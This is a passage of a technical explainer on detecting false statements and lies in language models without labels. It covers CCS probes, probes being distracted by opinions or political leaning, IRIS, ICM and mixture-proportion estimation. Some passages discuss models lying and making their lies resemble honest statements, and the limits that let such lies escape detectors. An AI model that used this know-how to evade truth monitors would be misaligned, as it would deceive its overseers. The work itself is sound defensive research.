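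So the training is label-free, but the full method used 100 labels. A linear probe trained directly on those labels would be a useful baseline for judging what the unlabeled answers add.

### When something else is more prominent

Farquhar and colleagues tested the prominence assumption by adding competing features to the text. They used three language models, the largest of which was DeepMind's Chinchilla, and trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starts.

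Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. With the standard wording, label-free probes identified the sentiment well. When the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the examples and "Shed" to the other half, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The principal-component method sorted the examples by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

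Both members of a contrast pair end in the same added word, so subtracting one from the other cancels the word's direct effect. The principal-component method must therefore have found an XOR of the added word and the answer, which is surprising because a model has no obvious use for that combination.

Few real datasets contain random words like these, but many contain opinions. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used text that introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated her view, which they chose at random. The probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. For a version of Google's T5 model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer,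 rather than tracking her beliefs.

A third experiment rules out simple word matching. The task was to name the topic of a text. Alice dislikes capitalism, so in the worked examples she always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company and the right answer otherwise. The prompt then ended with a new example on which she had given no opinion. When that example was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the ones that gave the right answer only in their random starting weights. The other label-free methods mostly stayed accurate.

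Small changes in prompt wording affected the label-free probes even without a planted feature. On TruthfulQA, instructions to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate for Chinchilla, though the effect was less consistent in the other models. A team without labels could not tell which wording was better.

### The case for truth

The planted features in these experiments were deliberately strong, so the results show that another feature can be more prominent than truth, but not how often this happens in ordinary text. Burns and colleagues expect truth to be prominent partly because representing what is true helps a model predict many kinds of text. In their experiments, CCS also sometimes worked when they trained it on a single contrast pair, so the direction can't have been hard to find. Probes carried over between tasks too, which they would not do if they had learned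 a quirk of one dataset. Those trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the text. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model stayed above 80%. This suggests that a probe can find the right answer when the model's output is wrong. However, correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the output, so the unusual text may simply have confused the model.

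Burns has also argued, more modestly, that even if several features behave like truth, there may be few enough to list, and then we only need to identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

How easily we can tell truth apart from these other features depends on how they relate to it. Suppose we had 100 candidates and 99 of them were unrelated to truth. Ten yes-or-no questions with known answers would usually be enough to find the one that tracks truth, since an unrelated candidate has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. But a candidate that follows the beliefs of a well-informed person might differ from the truth on only 2% of questions, so it would get all ten right 82% of the time. The questions on which it differs may also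 be ones that nobody can check.

### Three harder tests

Burns and colleagues worked with clear questions and balanced answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked what happens without these advantages. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models, before any training as assistants.

They compared three kinds of method. Some, including CCS and the principal-component method, use only unlabeled examples of the task. Others train a probe on an easier labeled task, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger, and rely on it carrying over. The third kind combines these approaches, for example by using the easy labels to decide how much weight each of many principal components gets. They tested prompting methods as well as probes. Prompting methods read the answer from the probabilities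 the model gives to words like "True" and "False". One of these, bootstrapped prompting, has the model label some examples, puts those labels into the prompt, and repeats.

#### Prominent features other than truth

In the first test, the models had to choose which of two solutions to a grade-school math problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues made a randomly chosen solution stand out in one of three ways.

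| What made the solution stand out | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

This partly supports the defenders of label-free methods, since the methods still found truth despite the superficial changes. But the professor's opinion is the most realistic of the three features, because people often tell a model what they or someone else believes.

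Features that occur naturally in the data misled the methods more. On a set of fact-checked political statements, where political leaning was unrelated to accuracy, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except the ensembles of principal components gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods meant to detect sexual content detected toxicity at least as well. The prompting methods usually failed too, so the problem isn't specific to probes.

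#### Unbalanced training sets

A team looking for rare failures can't expect a balanced training set. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the math training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and the principal-component method both did at least as well with no correct solutions as with a balanced set, but much worse with only correct solutions.

The good result is puzzling, because if every solution is wrong, correctness doesn't vary and centering should remove the signal. A possible explanation is that the model represents convincing wrong solutions as true and absurd ones as false, so a set of only wrong solutions could still vary along the model's truth direction. Correct solutions may vary less along it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

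Imbalance often hurt detection on the sequences of computer commands described earlier. Each sequence had ten commands, and the malicious ones downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was the probe trained on comparisons of numbers, not on the command data. It reached 0.87 with the larger model. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on a balanced set.

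Canavan and colleagues say length was one of the features that distracted the methods. It could not have helped them, because safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths. But a detector could have scored better by recognizing the style of a weaker model, which had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. So if anything, the low scores overstate how well the methods would do without this shortcut.

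Canavan and colleagues also used labels here, both to choose the layer and to decide which end of each fully label-free probe counted as dangerous. They picked the end that gave the higher AUROC, so no such probe could score below 0.5, even if it would have ranked safe sequences as more dangerous in practice.

#### Questions without an answer

Some statements are neither true nor false, at least as far as the model can tell. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the math solutions:

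relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of math scores, P is the set of political scores, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. The value is 0.5 if the two sets have the same distribution, and 0.91 if their means are equal but the political scores have a tenth of the variance of the math scores.

Every method that didn't train on labels for the task itself stayed below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the math problems. If the means are equal, a value below 0.6 implies that the political scores varied at least two-thirds as much as the math scores. CCS largely learned to separate math from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

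Statements like these also violate the mixture equation's assumption that each statement in the pool is either true or false. If a tenth of the pool is opinions, a method that compares the pool with verified truths would count them as falsehoods, because they don't resemble the truths. A team would have to remove the opinions or treat them as a third class.

### Asking the model

One alternative to prominence is to use what the model says when asked to check a statement. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) do this with IRIS, the method in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*. They ask a model to reason step by step about whether a statement is correct, then to give its confidence from 0 to 1. They use this confidence as a provisional label and train a small neural network to predict it from the activations at the end of the model's reasoning.

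The provisional labels contain errors, so training blends each one with the network's current prediction. If the model's confidence gives a statement a label of 0.9, the network predicts 0.3, and the label has a weight of 0.8, the new target is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. This keeps the network from copying every mistake. The labels also settle which side is true, because high confidence means "true".

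IRIS assumes that the model is usually right when it checks a statement and that its confidence reflects its accuracy. On simple factual statements, IRIS reached an average accuracy of 90.4%, close to the 91.3% of the same network trained with labels. Asking the model to reason and answer gave 87.5% alone, so most of the performance came from the model's own judgment. On harder sets, IRIS was less accurate and its assumption held less well.

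Blending the labels works best when errors are scattered at random. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it will confidently approve every statement based on that misconception, and the network can learn the misconception along with the truth. Assuming random errors is even riskier for lies, because a model that lies about a fact may also lie when asked to check the statement.

### Looking for labels that fit together

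Internal coherence maximization, or ICM, uses the model's judgment in a different way. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. They give each set the score

U = λ Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where yᵢ is the label of statement xᵢ and λ sets the balance between the two terms. To calculate each probability, they show the model the other statements with their labels and ask it to label xᵢ. If the labels follow a concept the model understands, each one should be easy to guess from the rest. The penalty for contradictions prevents trivial solutions, such as marking everything true. For math problems, for example, two different answers to the same question can't both be right.

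With two statements there are only four possible sets of labels, but with 1,000 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so Wen and colleagues search step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. Pick a statement and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

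They then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or use them as examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for IRIS and ICM.

| Test set | CCS | New method | Same approach with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS: simple factual statements | 63.2 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| IRIS: ChatGPT's answers to hard questions | 56.9 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| IRIS: continuations of Wikipedia articles | 56.8 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
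| ICM: math solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| ICM: TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |

Some of ICM's lead over CCS may come from fine-tuning the whole model, whereas CCS trains only a linear probe. But Wen and colleagues also gave CCS an advantage by using the layer and the side that produced its highest accuracy. The models might also have seen the test questions and their answers during training. Wen and colleagues could not check this for Llama because its training data are not public.

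Wen and colleagues present ICM as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues, since many features satisfy simple logical rules but fewer make labels easy to predict from one another. One of their results supports this. On TruthfulQA, removing the penalty for contradictions made only a moderate difference, so the predictability of the labels mattered most. The words "True" and "False" in the prompt also seem to determine which group of claims gets which label. When Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, accuracy fell somewhat but didn't collapse.

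Still, truth isn't the only concept that can make labels predictable. With a different prompt, ICM predicted whether a man or a woman had written a blog post about 80% of the time, against 60% for human judges. ICM fails when the intended concept isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on picking the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun, and it was no more accurate than guessing.

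It is more worrying when the prompt asks for truth but another concept fits better. Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapped prompting followed political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness. They used this method instead of running ICM because it takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. ICM may have the same weakness. Its check for contradictions could help in some cases, but labels that mark every liberal claim as true can be easy to predict and free of obvious contradictions.

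*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of when such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a set of answers, and it relates ICM and bootstrapping to the search for the most coherent set. It proves that this search succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the data well. For a truth detector, this means roughly that the model must assign a higher joint probability to the true answers than to a consistent set of misconceptions. This assumption is more specific than prominence, but a team can't tell from the unlabeled statements whether it holds. The team can test it on questions with known answers, but would then have to assume that the model is just as reliable on the rest.

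## Estimating the share of falsehoods from verified truths

A team that has verified truths as well as a pool can observe P_T directly if the verified truths are a representative sample of all true statements (the SCAR assumption). In practice they often aren't, because of how people choose what to verify. If the assumption holds, a team with enough data knows P_T and P_U, and needs only α to work out P_F and the error rates of any detector.

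### How many truths fit in the pool

The earlier pool of 10,000 statements is divided into four bins. Suppose 50% of the verified truths fall in bin A, 35% in B, 12.5% in C and 2.5% in D. The truths in the pool must then follow the same proportions.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements in the pool | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Truths if α = 0.6 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 750 | 150 |
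| Truths if α = 0.8 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Truths if α = 0.9 | 4,500 | 3,150 | 1,125 | 225 |

The share of truths in the pool, α, cannot be 0.9, because that would put 4,500 truths in a bin of 4,000 statements. A share of 0.8 would exactly fill the bin, and any smaller share is also possible, including α = 0, where the whole pool is false. The verified truths therefore limit α to the range from 0 to 0.8 but don't determine its value.

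The same thing happens with any distributions. If α is the right share, we can reclassify some truths, making up a share δ of the pool, as falsehoods:

P_U = (α − δ)P_T + (1 − α + δ)P_F′, where P_F′ = [(1 − α)P_F + δP_T] / (1 − α + δ)

Some of the new falsehoods may look exactly like truths, and nothing in the data rules this out. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) point out in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that this ambiguity would remain even with infinite data.

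The data determine the top of the range, α⁺, the largest share of P_T that fits inside P_U. It equals the smallest value of P_U(S)/P_T(S) over all regions S that contain any truths. The ratios in the four bins are 0.8, 0.86, 1.6 and 4, so α⁺ is 0.8.

To relate α⁺ to α, let β be the largest share of P_T that fits inside P_F. Substituting the mixture equation into the ratio gives

α⁺ = α + (1 − α)β

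Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, point out that the popular estimators that assume no particular shape for the distributions all estimate α⁺. If the pool contains any falsehoods, these estimators are right only when β is zero; otherwise they count some falsehoods as truths.

### Irreducibility and anchor sets

In these terms, irreducibility is the condition that β = 0. Blanchard and colleagues prove that whenever P_T and P_U differ, exactly one split satisfies this condition, the one with the fewest falsehoods. This makes α identifiable, but it also means no data of this kind could show that the assumption is wrong.

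Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) prove in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* that the highest probability of a statement being true given its activations is α/α⁺. Irreducibility therefore requires regions where this probability is arbitrarily close to 1. In the table, if α is 0.8, every statement in bin A is true. If α is 0.6, only 75% of statements in even the best bin are true, and irreducibility fails. The condition allows the classes to overlap heavily elsewhere and doesn't require any region where falsehood is certain.

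An anchor set is a region that contains some truths and no falsehoods. Requiring one is stricter than requiring irreducibility, which can hold when falsehoods become steadily rarer but never disappear. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the labeled class is at least as spread out as the other.

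Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve centered on 2 for truths and on 0 for falsehoods, both with a standard deviation of 1. Half the truths and 2.3% of the falsehoods score above 2, while 2.3% of the truths and 0.003% of the falsehoods score above 4. As the cutoff rises, the share of falsehoods above it divided by the share of truths above it keeps falling toward zero, so irreducibility holds, but some falsehoods score above every cutoff.

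The condition about spread matters for language models. If the falsehoods in this example had a standard deviation of 2, their density would exceed that of truths at both extremes and would never fall below 26% of it anywhere, so β would be 0.26. With 20% falsehoods, an estimator using these scores would find only 15%. HaloScope can benefit when falsehoods are more scattered than truths, but the same scatter can make the share of falsehoods harder to estimate. When both classes follow bell curves in many dimensions, irreducibility holds if truths spread more widely than falsehoods in at least one direction.

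### Best bin estimation

With finite data, the smallest ratio over all regions is useless as an estimate, because some tiny region will contain a verified truth and no statement from the pool, which makes the ratio zero. Activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, so their space contains a vast number of such regions.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, show that replacing each vector with a single score still allows the same α⁺ to be recovered. The score comes from a classifier trained to separate the verified truths from the pool. It must rank statements in the right order, but it doesn't have to be an accurate probability.

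Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, use such a classifier in a method they call best bin estimation:

1. Set aside part of the verified truths and part of the pool. Train a classifier on the rest to tell the two sets apart.
2. Score the statements set aside. A high score means that a statement resembles the verified truths.
3. For each cutoff c, find the share of truths, q_T(c), and the share of pool statements, q_U(c), that score at least c. Apart from sampling error, α cannot exceed q_U(c)/q_T(c), because the truths alone would contribute αq_T(c) to the pool's share.
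4. Choose the cutoff with the smallest sum of this ratio and an error margin.
5. Use the ratio at that cutoff, without the margin, as the estimate of α.

If n_T and n_U are the numbers of truths and pool statements set aside, the margin is

[√(ln(4/d)/2n_U) + √(ln(4/d)/2n_T)] / q_T(c)

where d is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. (Garg and colleagues multiply it by a factor slightly above 1.) Here is an example with 500 truths, 5,000 pool statements, a true α of 0.8 and d = 0.1:

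| Truths above the cutoff | Pool statements above it | Ratio | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 3,900 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 2,430 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.60 | 8.00 | 8.60 |

At the lowest cutoff, 300 of the 1,000 falsehoods score above it, which inflates the ratio. At the highest cutoff, the ratio is based on five truths and is far too low by chance. The method selects the row with 300 truths and estimates α at 0.81, so its estimate of the share of falsehoods is 19% instead of 20%. The estimate is one percentage point too low because 30 falsehoods score above that cutoff. Garg and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, falsehoods above the cutoff can only raise the estimate of α.

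The sum in the last column supports a more cautious claim. With 90% confidence, α is at most about 0.94, so at least 6% of the pool is false. With ten times as much data, the margin at the same cutoff would shrink to about 0.04, and the team could claim that at least 15% is false.

Best bin estimation needs an anchor set at the top of the scores, meaning a cutoff that some truths but no falsehoods score above. Garg and colleagues tested how close real classifiers come to this, using data in which half the unlabeled examples belonged to the labeled class. The table gives the average absolute error in α.

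| Method | Film reviews | Photographs of cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Best bin estimation | 0.011 | 0.176 |
| Best bin estimation with retraining | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Kernel estimator | not tested | 0.331 |

The retraining variant repeatedly estimates α, removes that share of the pool (the statements that most resemble the labeled truths), and trains the classifier further on what is left. Without the removal, large classifiers memorize the unlabeled truths as members of the pool and stop giving them high scores. For plain best bin estimation, the researchers avoided this problem by using labels from both classes to decide when to stop training, which a team with only verified truths couldn't do.

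The result on film reviews is encouraging for text, but positive and negative reviews use quite different words. The error of 0.011 is also small only relative to the share of negative reviews, which was half. If 1% of a model's statements were false, an error of that size could reduce the estimated share to zero.

### The kernel estimator

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, estimate α without training a classifier. For each candidate value of α, they calculate the falsehood distribution it implies, (P_U − αP_T)/(1 − α), and measure how far this is from being a possible distribution. In the four-bin example, α = 0.8 implies that bin A contains none of the falsehoods, which is possible, but α = 0.9 implies that it contains −50% of them, which is impossible. The distance is zero up to α⁺ and positive above it, so they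 use the value at which the distance starts to rise as the estimate.

The method measures the distance without dividing the data into bins. It uses a formula called a kernel to define many functions of the data, and represents each distribution by the averages of those functions. It then compares the result with the nearest weighted average of the observed examples. Sampling error makes the distance slightly positive even below α⁺, so the method looks for the point where the distance or its slope passes a threshold.

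Their guarantee requires a condition similar to an anchor set. The kernel must provide a function whose average is close to its lowest possible value over falsehoods and clearly higher over truths. According to Garg and colleagues, this was the first practical algorithm proved to converge to the true share, but it does poorly on data with many dimensions. They had to compress each image to 50 numbers to use it, and a team working with activations would probably have to compress them too.

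### Why convergence can be arbitrarily slow

Assuming only irreducibility, Blanchard and colleagues constructed an estimator that converges to α as the two samples grow. But nobody can say in advance how much data is enough. They proved that for any estimator and any sample sizes, the average error exceeds a constant for some distributions, and that this constant doesn't depend on the sample sizes.

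The region where truth is nearly certain can be arbitrarily small. Suppose falsehoods look exactly like truths, except that one truth in a million falls in a region that falsehoods never reach. Irreducibility holds, but a team with 1,000 verified truths has only a 0.1% chance of seeing even one from that region, so its data will look the same as if the pool contained no falsehoods.

An anchor set of reasonable size solves this. In *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, Scott (2015) proved a convergence rate under an added assumption, which Yao and colleagues identify as the existence of an anchor set. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The error also depends on the size of the anchor set. If the set contains 1% of all truths, only about 10 of 1,000 verified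 truths will fall in it, and an estimate based on them will typically be off by about a third. With 100,000 verified truths and a pool ten times larger, the typical error is about 3%.

### Errors that the model believes

This literature was not written about language models, so applying its irreducibility condition to them is an inference from the theorems. The main difficulty is sincere errors, which are false statements that the model represents as true, such as popular misconceptions it has learned. If the activations for these errors have the same distribution as those for truths, P_F is a mixture that includes P_T, and irreducibility fails.

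Suppose that 30% of the statements in a pool of 10,000 are false, and that a third of the falsehoods look exactly like truths. The pool then contains 7,000 truths, 1,000 sincere errors and 2,000 falsehoods that look different. The formula gives

α⁺ = 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8

so even with unlimited data the estimator puts the share of falsehoods at 20%. P_T and P_U would be exactly the same if the pool contained 8,000 truths and no sincere errors. Even in the region with the highest share of truths, only 7,000 of 8,000 statements are true, or 87.5%.

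The same estimate could be correct for the share of lies. The labeled class is then honest statements, which include sincere errors. If the other 2,000 falsehoods are all lies, the pool contains 8,000 honest statements and 20% lies, which matches the estimate. Irreducibility now requires only that some honest statements have activations that no lies share. This is plausible if the model represents the contradiction between its statement and its knowledge, unless it has learned to make its lies resemble honest statements. The 2,000 might also include guesses that the model represents as neither true nor false, and the estimator would count these as lies.

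Sincere errors don't always prevent a good estimate of the share of falsehoods either. Irreducibility fails only if they cover every kind of truth, and models seldom make mistakes about simple arithmetic or the capitals of large countries. Activations also carry information about a statement's subject. If 99% of the pool's statements on some easy subject are true, that region gives a ratio of 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, and the estimated share of falsehoods would be 29%. But the estimate then requires the verified truths to cover easy and hard subjects in the same proportions as the truths in the pool, which is a demanding condition.

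#### Repairing the estimate

Yao and colleagues propose a method called regrouping for cases where irreducibility fails. They choose a small region A where falsehoods are rare and treat the falsehoods in it as truths. The remaining falsehoods all lie outside A, so A becomes an anchor set. The share to estimate changes from α to α + (1 − α)P_F(A). In the example, if A contained 3% of the falsehoods, this share would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.709, much closer to 0.7 than the original 0.8. In their experiments, regrouping produced smaller errors than earlier estimators.

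Regrouping can't restore identifiability, though. The theorem requires knowing how many falsehoods fall in the region, and the team doesn't know this. P_T and P_U are the same whether the pool contains 20% or 30% falsehoods, so any calculation based only on them gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

Zhu and colleagues use additional labels instead. They prove that, within any region, α equals the smallest ratio P_U/P_T multiplied by the highest probability of truth. The region can be any set of statements that annotators can check. In the example, the team could check 200 of the truth-like statements. If 175 are true, the estimate of α is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

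They also show how to do this with an existing estimator:

1. Discard 12.5% of the truth-like statements at random, which leaves 7,000 of them and a pool of 9,000.
2. Run the estimator on the smaller pool. It finds that 7,000/9,000, or 78%, are truths.
3. Multiply this by the share of the pool that was kept, 0.9, to get 0.7.

If the team knows only an upper limit on how often truth-like statements are true, this procedure still never makes the bias worse.

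However, a team that can check 200 truth-like statements could usually check 200 random ones instead. That would estimate α directly, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The method of Zhu and colleagues reduces the standard error to about 1.9 points in the example, ignoring any error in the 0.8. Their method is more useful when annotators can check statements on some subjects but not others.

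### An alarm but not an all-clear

Because α⁺ can be too high but not too low, 1 − α⁺ is a lower bound on the share of falsehoods. In their work on novelty detection, Blanchard and colleagues show how to get such a bound from any detector. If the detector flags a share u of the pool and a share t of the verified truths, then

share of falsehoods ≥ (u − t)/(1 − t)

If f is the share of falsehoods in the pool, flagged truths make up at most (1 − f)t of it, and flagged falsehoods make up at most f.

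The earlier probe passed 900 of 1,000 verified truths and 7,400 of 10,000 pool statements. It flagged 10% of the truths and 26% of the pool, so at least 0.16/0.9, or 17.8%, of the pool is false. Allowing for sampling error lowers this minimum to about 15.5% with 90% confidence, provided the team didn't use the same statements to train or choose the probe.

The bound is valid however the detector was built, so a label-free probe will do, even if it tracks something other than truth. A probe that follows a character's opinions would flag truths and falsehoods at similar rates, giving a bound near zero, which is uninformative but not wrong. A probe with its two sides swapped would flag a larger share of the verified truths than of the pool, making the bound negative. However, opinions left in the pool would inflate the bound.

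No comparable upper bound exists. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, unless the data can take only finitely many values, any upper confidence limit that works for all distributions must be trivial. This holds even under irreducibility, because falsehoods might differ from truths only in a region too small to show up in the sample. An estimate of 20% therefore justifies an alarm, but an estimate of 0% doesn't show that the model is accurate, because a team would also get 0% if every falsehood were a sincere error that looked like a truth.

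Some safety guarantees depend on the missing upper limit. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues guarantee that a detector will catch a given share of "alien" examples, those from classes absent from the labeled data. Their guarantee uses an upper bound on the share of examples that are alien. When no bound is available, they estimate that share.

The estimate can fail if the verified truths contain mistakes, a problem studied by Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, and by Jain and colleagues. Suppose 5% of the "verified truths" are actually false, and that each class has an anchor set. If the pool is 20% false, α⁺, the estimated maximum share of truths, rises from 0.8 to 0.8/0.95, or 0.84. The estimated share of falsehoods falls to 16%, which is still a valid lower bound. But if only 1% of the pool is false, falsehoods are five times as common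 in the verified set as in the pool. The smallest ratio of pool frequency to verified frequency is then 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the estimator reports 80% falsehoods. Measuring rare falsehoods therefore requires a verified set with a smaller share of falsehoods than the pool.

When it is cleaner, the team can correct for the mistakes by also estimating the largest share of the pool's distribution that fits inside the verified set. With a pool that is 20% false, this share is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The formula of Jain and colleagues then recovers α:

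α = 0.842 × (1 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.842 × 0.25) = 0.8

This requires irreducibility in both directions, so that neither class contains a copy of the other.

### Training a detector when α is unknown

A team could try to train a detector without estimating α. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) looks for scores that make the pool resemble the verified truths when each statement is weighted by its score. Doubling every score would leave the relative weights unchanged, so the data determine the scores only up to a constant factor. The paper sets the highest score to 1, which is correct if the anchor-set condition holds, meaning that some statements are certainly true. In the example with sincere errors, the truth-like statements would get a score of 1 instead of the correct 0.875.

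Mansouri and Ben-David ask what a learner can guarantee without any such condition. If some classifier in the class under consideration makes no errors, the learner doesn't need to know α. It can choose the classifier that accepts all the verified truths and as few pool statements as possible. But if sincere errors look exactly like truths, no detector that reads activations is perfect. In that case the best possible guarantee is an error rate of

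max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α)

times that of the best classifier in the class, plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. When 1% of statements are false, the factor is 0.99/0.01 = 99.

No algorithm can improve on this factor in general. Suppose every statement has the same activations, and 1% of the statements are false in one pool and 99% in another. The verified truths and the unlabeled statements look the same in both cases, so the learner must give the same answer. If it marks everything true, it is wrong about 99% of the second pool, and if it marks everything false, it is wrong about 99% of the first. The best classifier for each pool is wrong about only 1%. Giving the learner the best classifier's error rate wouldn't help, because it is the same for both pools.

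This is a worst case, with classes that overlap completely. Under irreducibility, the team could estimate α and the factor would approach 1 as the data grew. Rough knowledge of α also helps a great deal. The algorithm that Mansouri and Ben-David analyze minimizes

(share of the pool marked true) + γ × (share of verified truths marked false)

For any γ of at least α, the factor is the larger of (γ − α)/α and α/(γ − α). A team that knows α can set γ = 2α, which makes the factor 1, so it loses nothing. The table shows what happens when 1% of statements are false and the team does not know α exactly.

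| What the team knows | Choice of γ | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about α | 1 | 99 |
| At least half the statements are true | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| About 95% are true | 1.9 | 1.09 |

Knowing only that most statements are true therefore removes nearly all of the penalty. But a small factor doesn't guarantee a useful detector when falsehoods are rare. If 1% of statements are false and the best classifier is wrong about 0.6% of all statements, a factor of 1.94 allows an error rate of almost 1.2%. That is worse than the 1% error rate of a detector that misses every falsehood by marking everything true.

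## Which true statements get verified

Estimating α from verified truths relies on SCAR, the assumption that every truth has the same propensity of being verified, e(x) = c, whatever its length, subject or activations. Bekker and Davis say the assumption is popular because it lets a team train an ordinary classifier on PU data and correct the output afterwards.

### Rescaling an ordinary classifier

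Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived the correction for the one-sample setting. The team trains a classifier to tell verified statements from unverified ones, as if the unverified ones were all false. The output g(x) then estimates the probability that a statement with activations x is verified. Nobody verifies a falsehood, so

g(x) = P(verified | x) = P(true | x) · P(verified | true, x) = P(true | x) · e(x)

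Under SCAR the last factor is c, and

g(x) = c · P(true | x)

The classifier therefore ranks statements correctly, even though most truths are labeled as falsehoods in its training data. Dividing its output by c gives the probability that a statement is true, so no output should exceed c. If c is 0.2, an output of 0.18 means a 90% chance of being true, and the cutoff for "more likely true than false" is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

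These probabilities cover all statements, including verified ones. Among unverified statements, the probability of truth is slightly lower because verification has removed some truths. With Elkan and Noto's formula for unverified statements, the 90% becomes 88%. If the verified truths come from a separate source, the probability of truth is proportional to the odds g/(1 − g) rather than to g, but the ranking by g is still correct.

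Elkan and Noto recommend estimating c by averaging the classifier's output over verified examples held out of training. In an illustration with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labeled 20% of the positives and estimated c at 0.193 from 20 held-out examples. But their derivation assumes that every verified example is certain to be positive given its features, which is false when the classes overlap. Suppose that three quarters of truths have activations that indicate a 90% chance of being true, and the rest have activations that indicate 30%. With c = 0.2, the average output over verified truths is 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.15. Dividing by 0.15 instead of 0.2 makes every probability a third too high, so the 90% becomes an impossible 120%. The ranking of statements doesn't depend on c.

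### Easy truths and clumsy lies

People rarely choose at random what to verify. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that labeled examples may be the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of blocklists, which tend to contain widely known kinds of malicious data, and diagnoses, which are usually limited to well-understood diseases.

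I expect the same of statements. A fact-checker can confirm the capital of France in seconds, but may need a day for a claim about a medieval land dispute or the ninth step of a calculation. Databases of facts also cover famous subjects better than obscure ones. Verified truths will therefore tend to be short, easy to check and about famous subjects, and the lies that get caught will likewise be mostly clumsy ones.

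Suppose a team has 20,000 statements, half on easy subjects and half on hard ones. In each half, 5,000 statements have a 90% chance of being true, given their activations, and the other 5,000 have a 30% chance, so each half contains 6,000 truths. The team verifies 35% of the easy truths and 5% of the hard ones, so c, the share of all truths that get verified, is 20%.

| Subject | Chance of being true | Truths | Verified | Output g(x) | g(x)/c |
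|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 4,500 | 1,575 | 0.315 | 1.575 |
| Easy | 30% | 1,500 | 525 | 0.105 | 0.525 |
| Hard | 90% | 4,500 | 225 | 0.045 | 0.225 |
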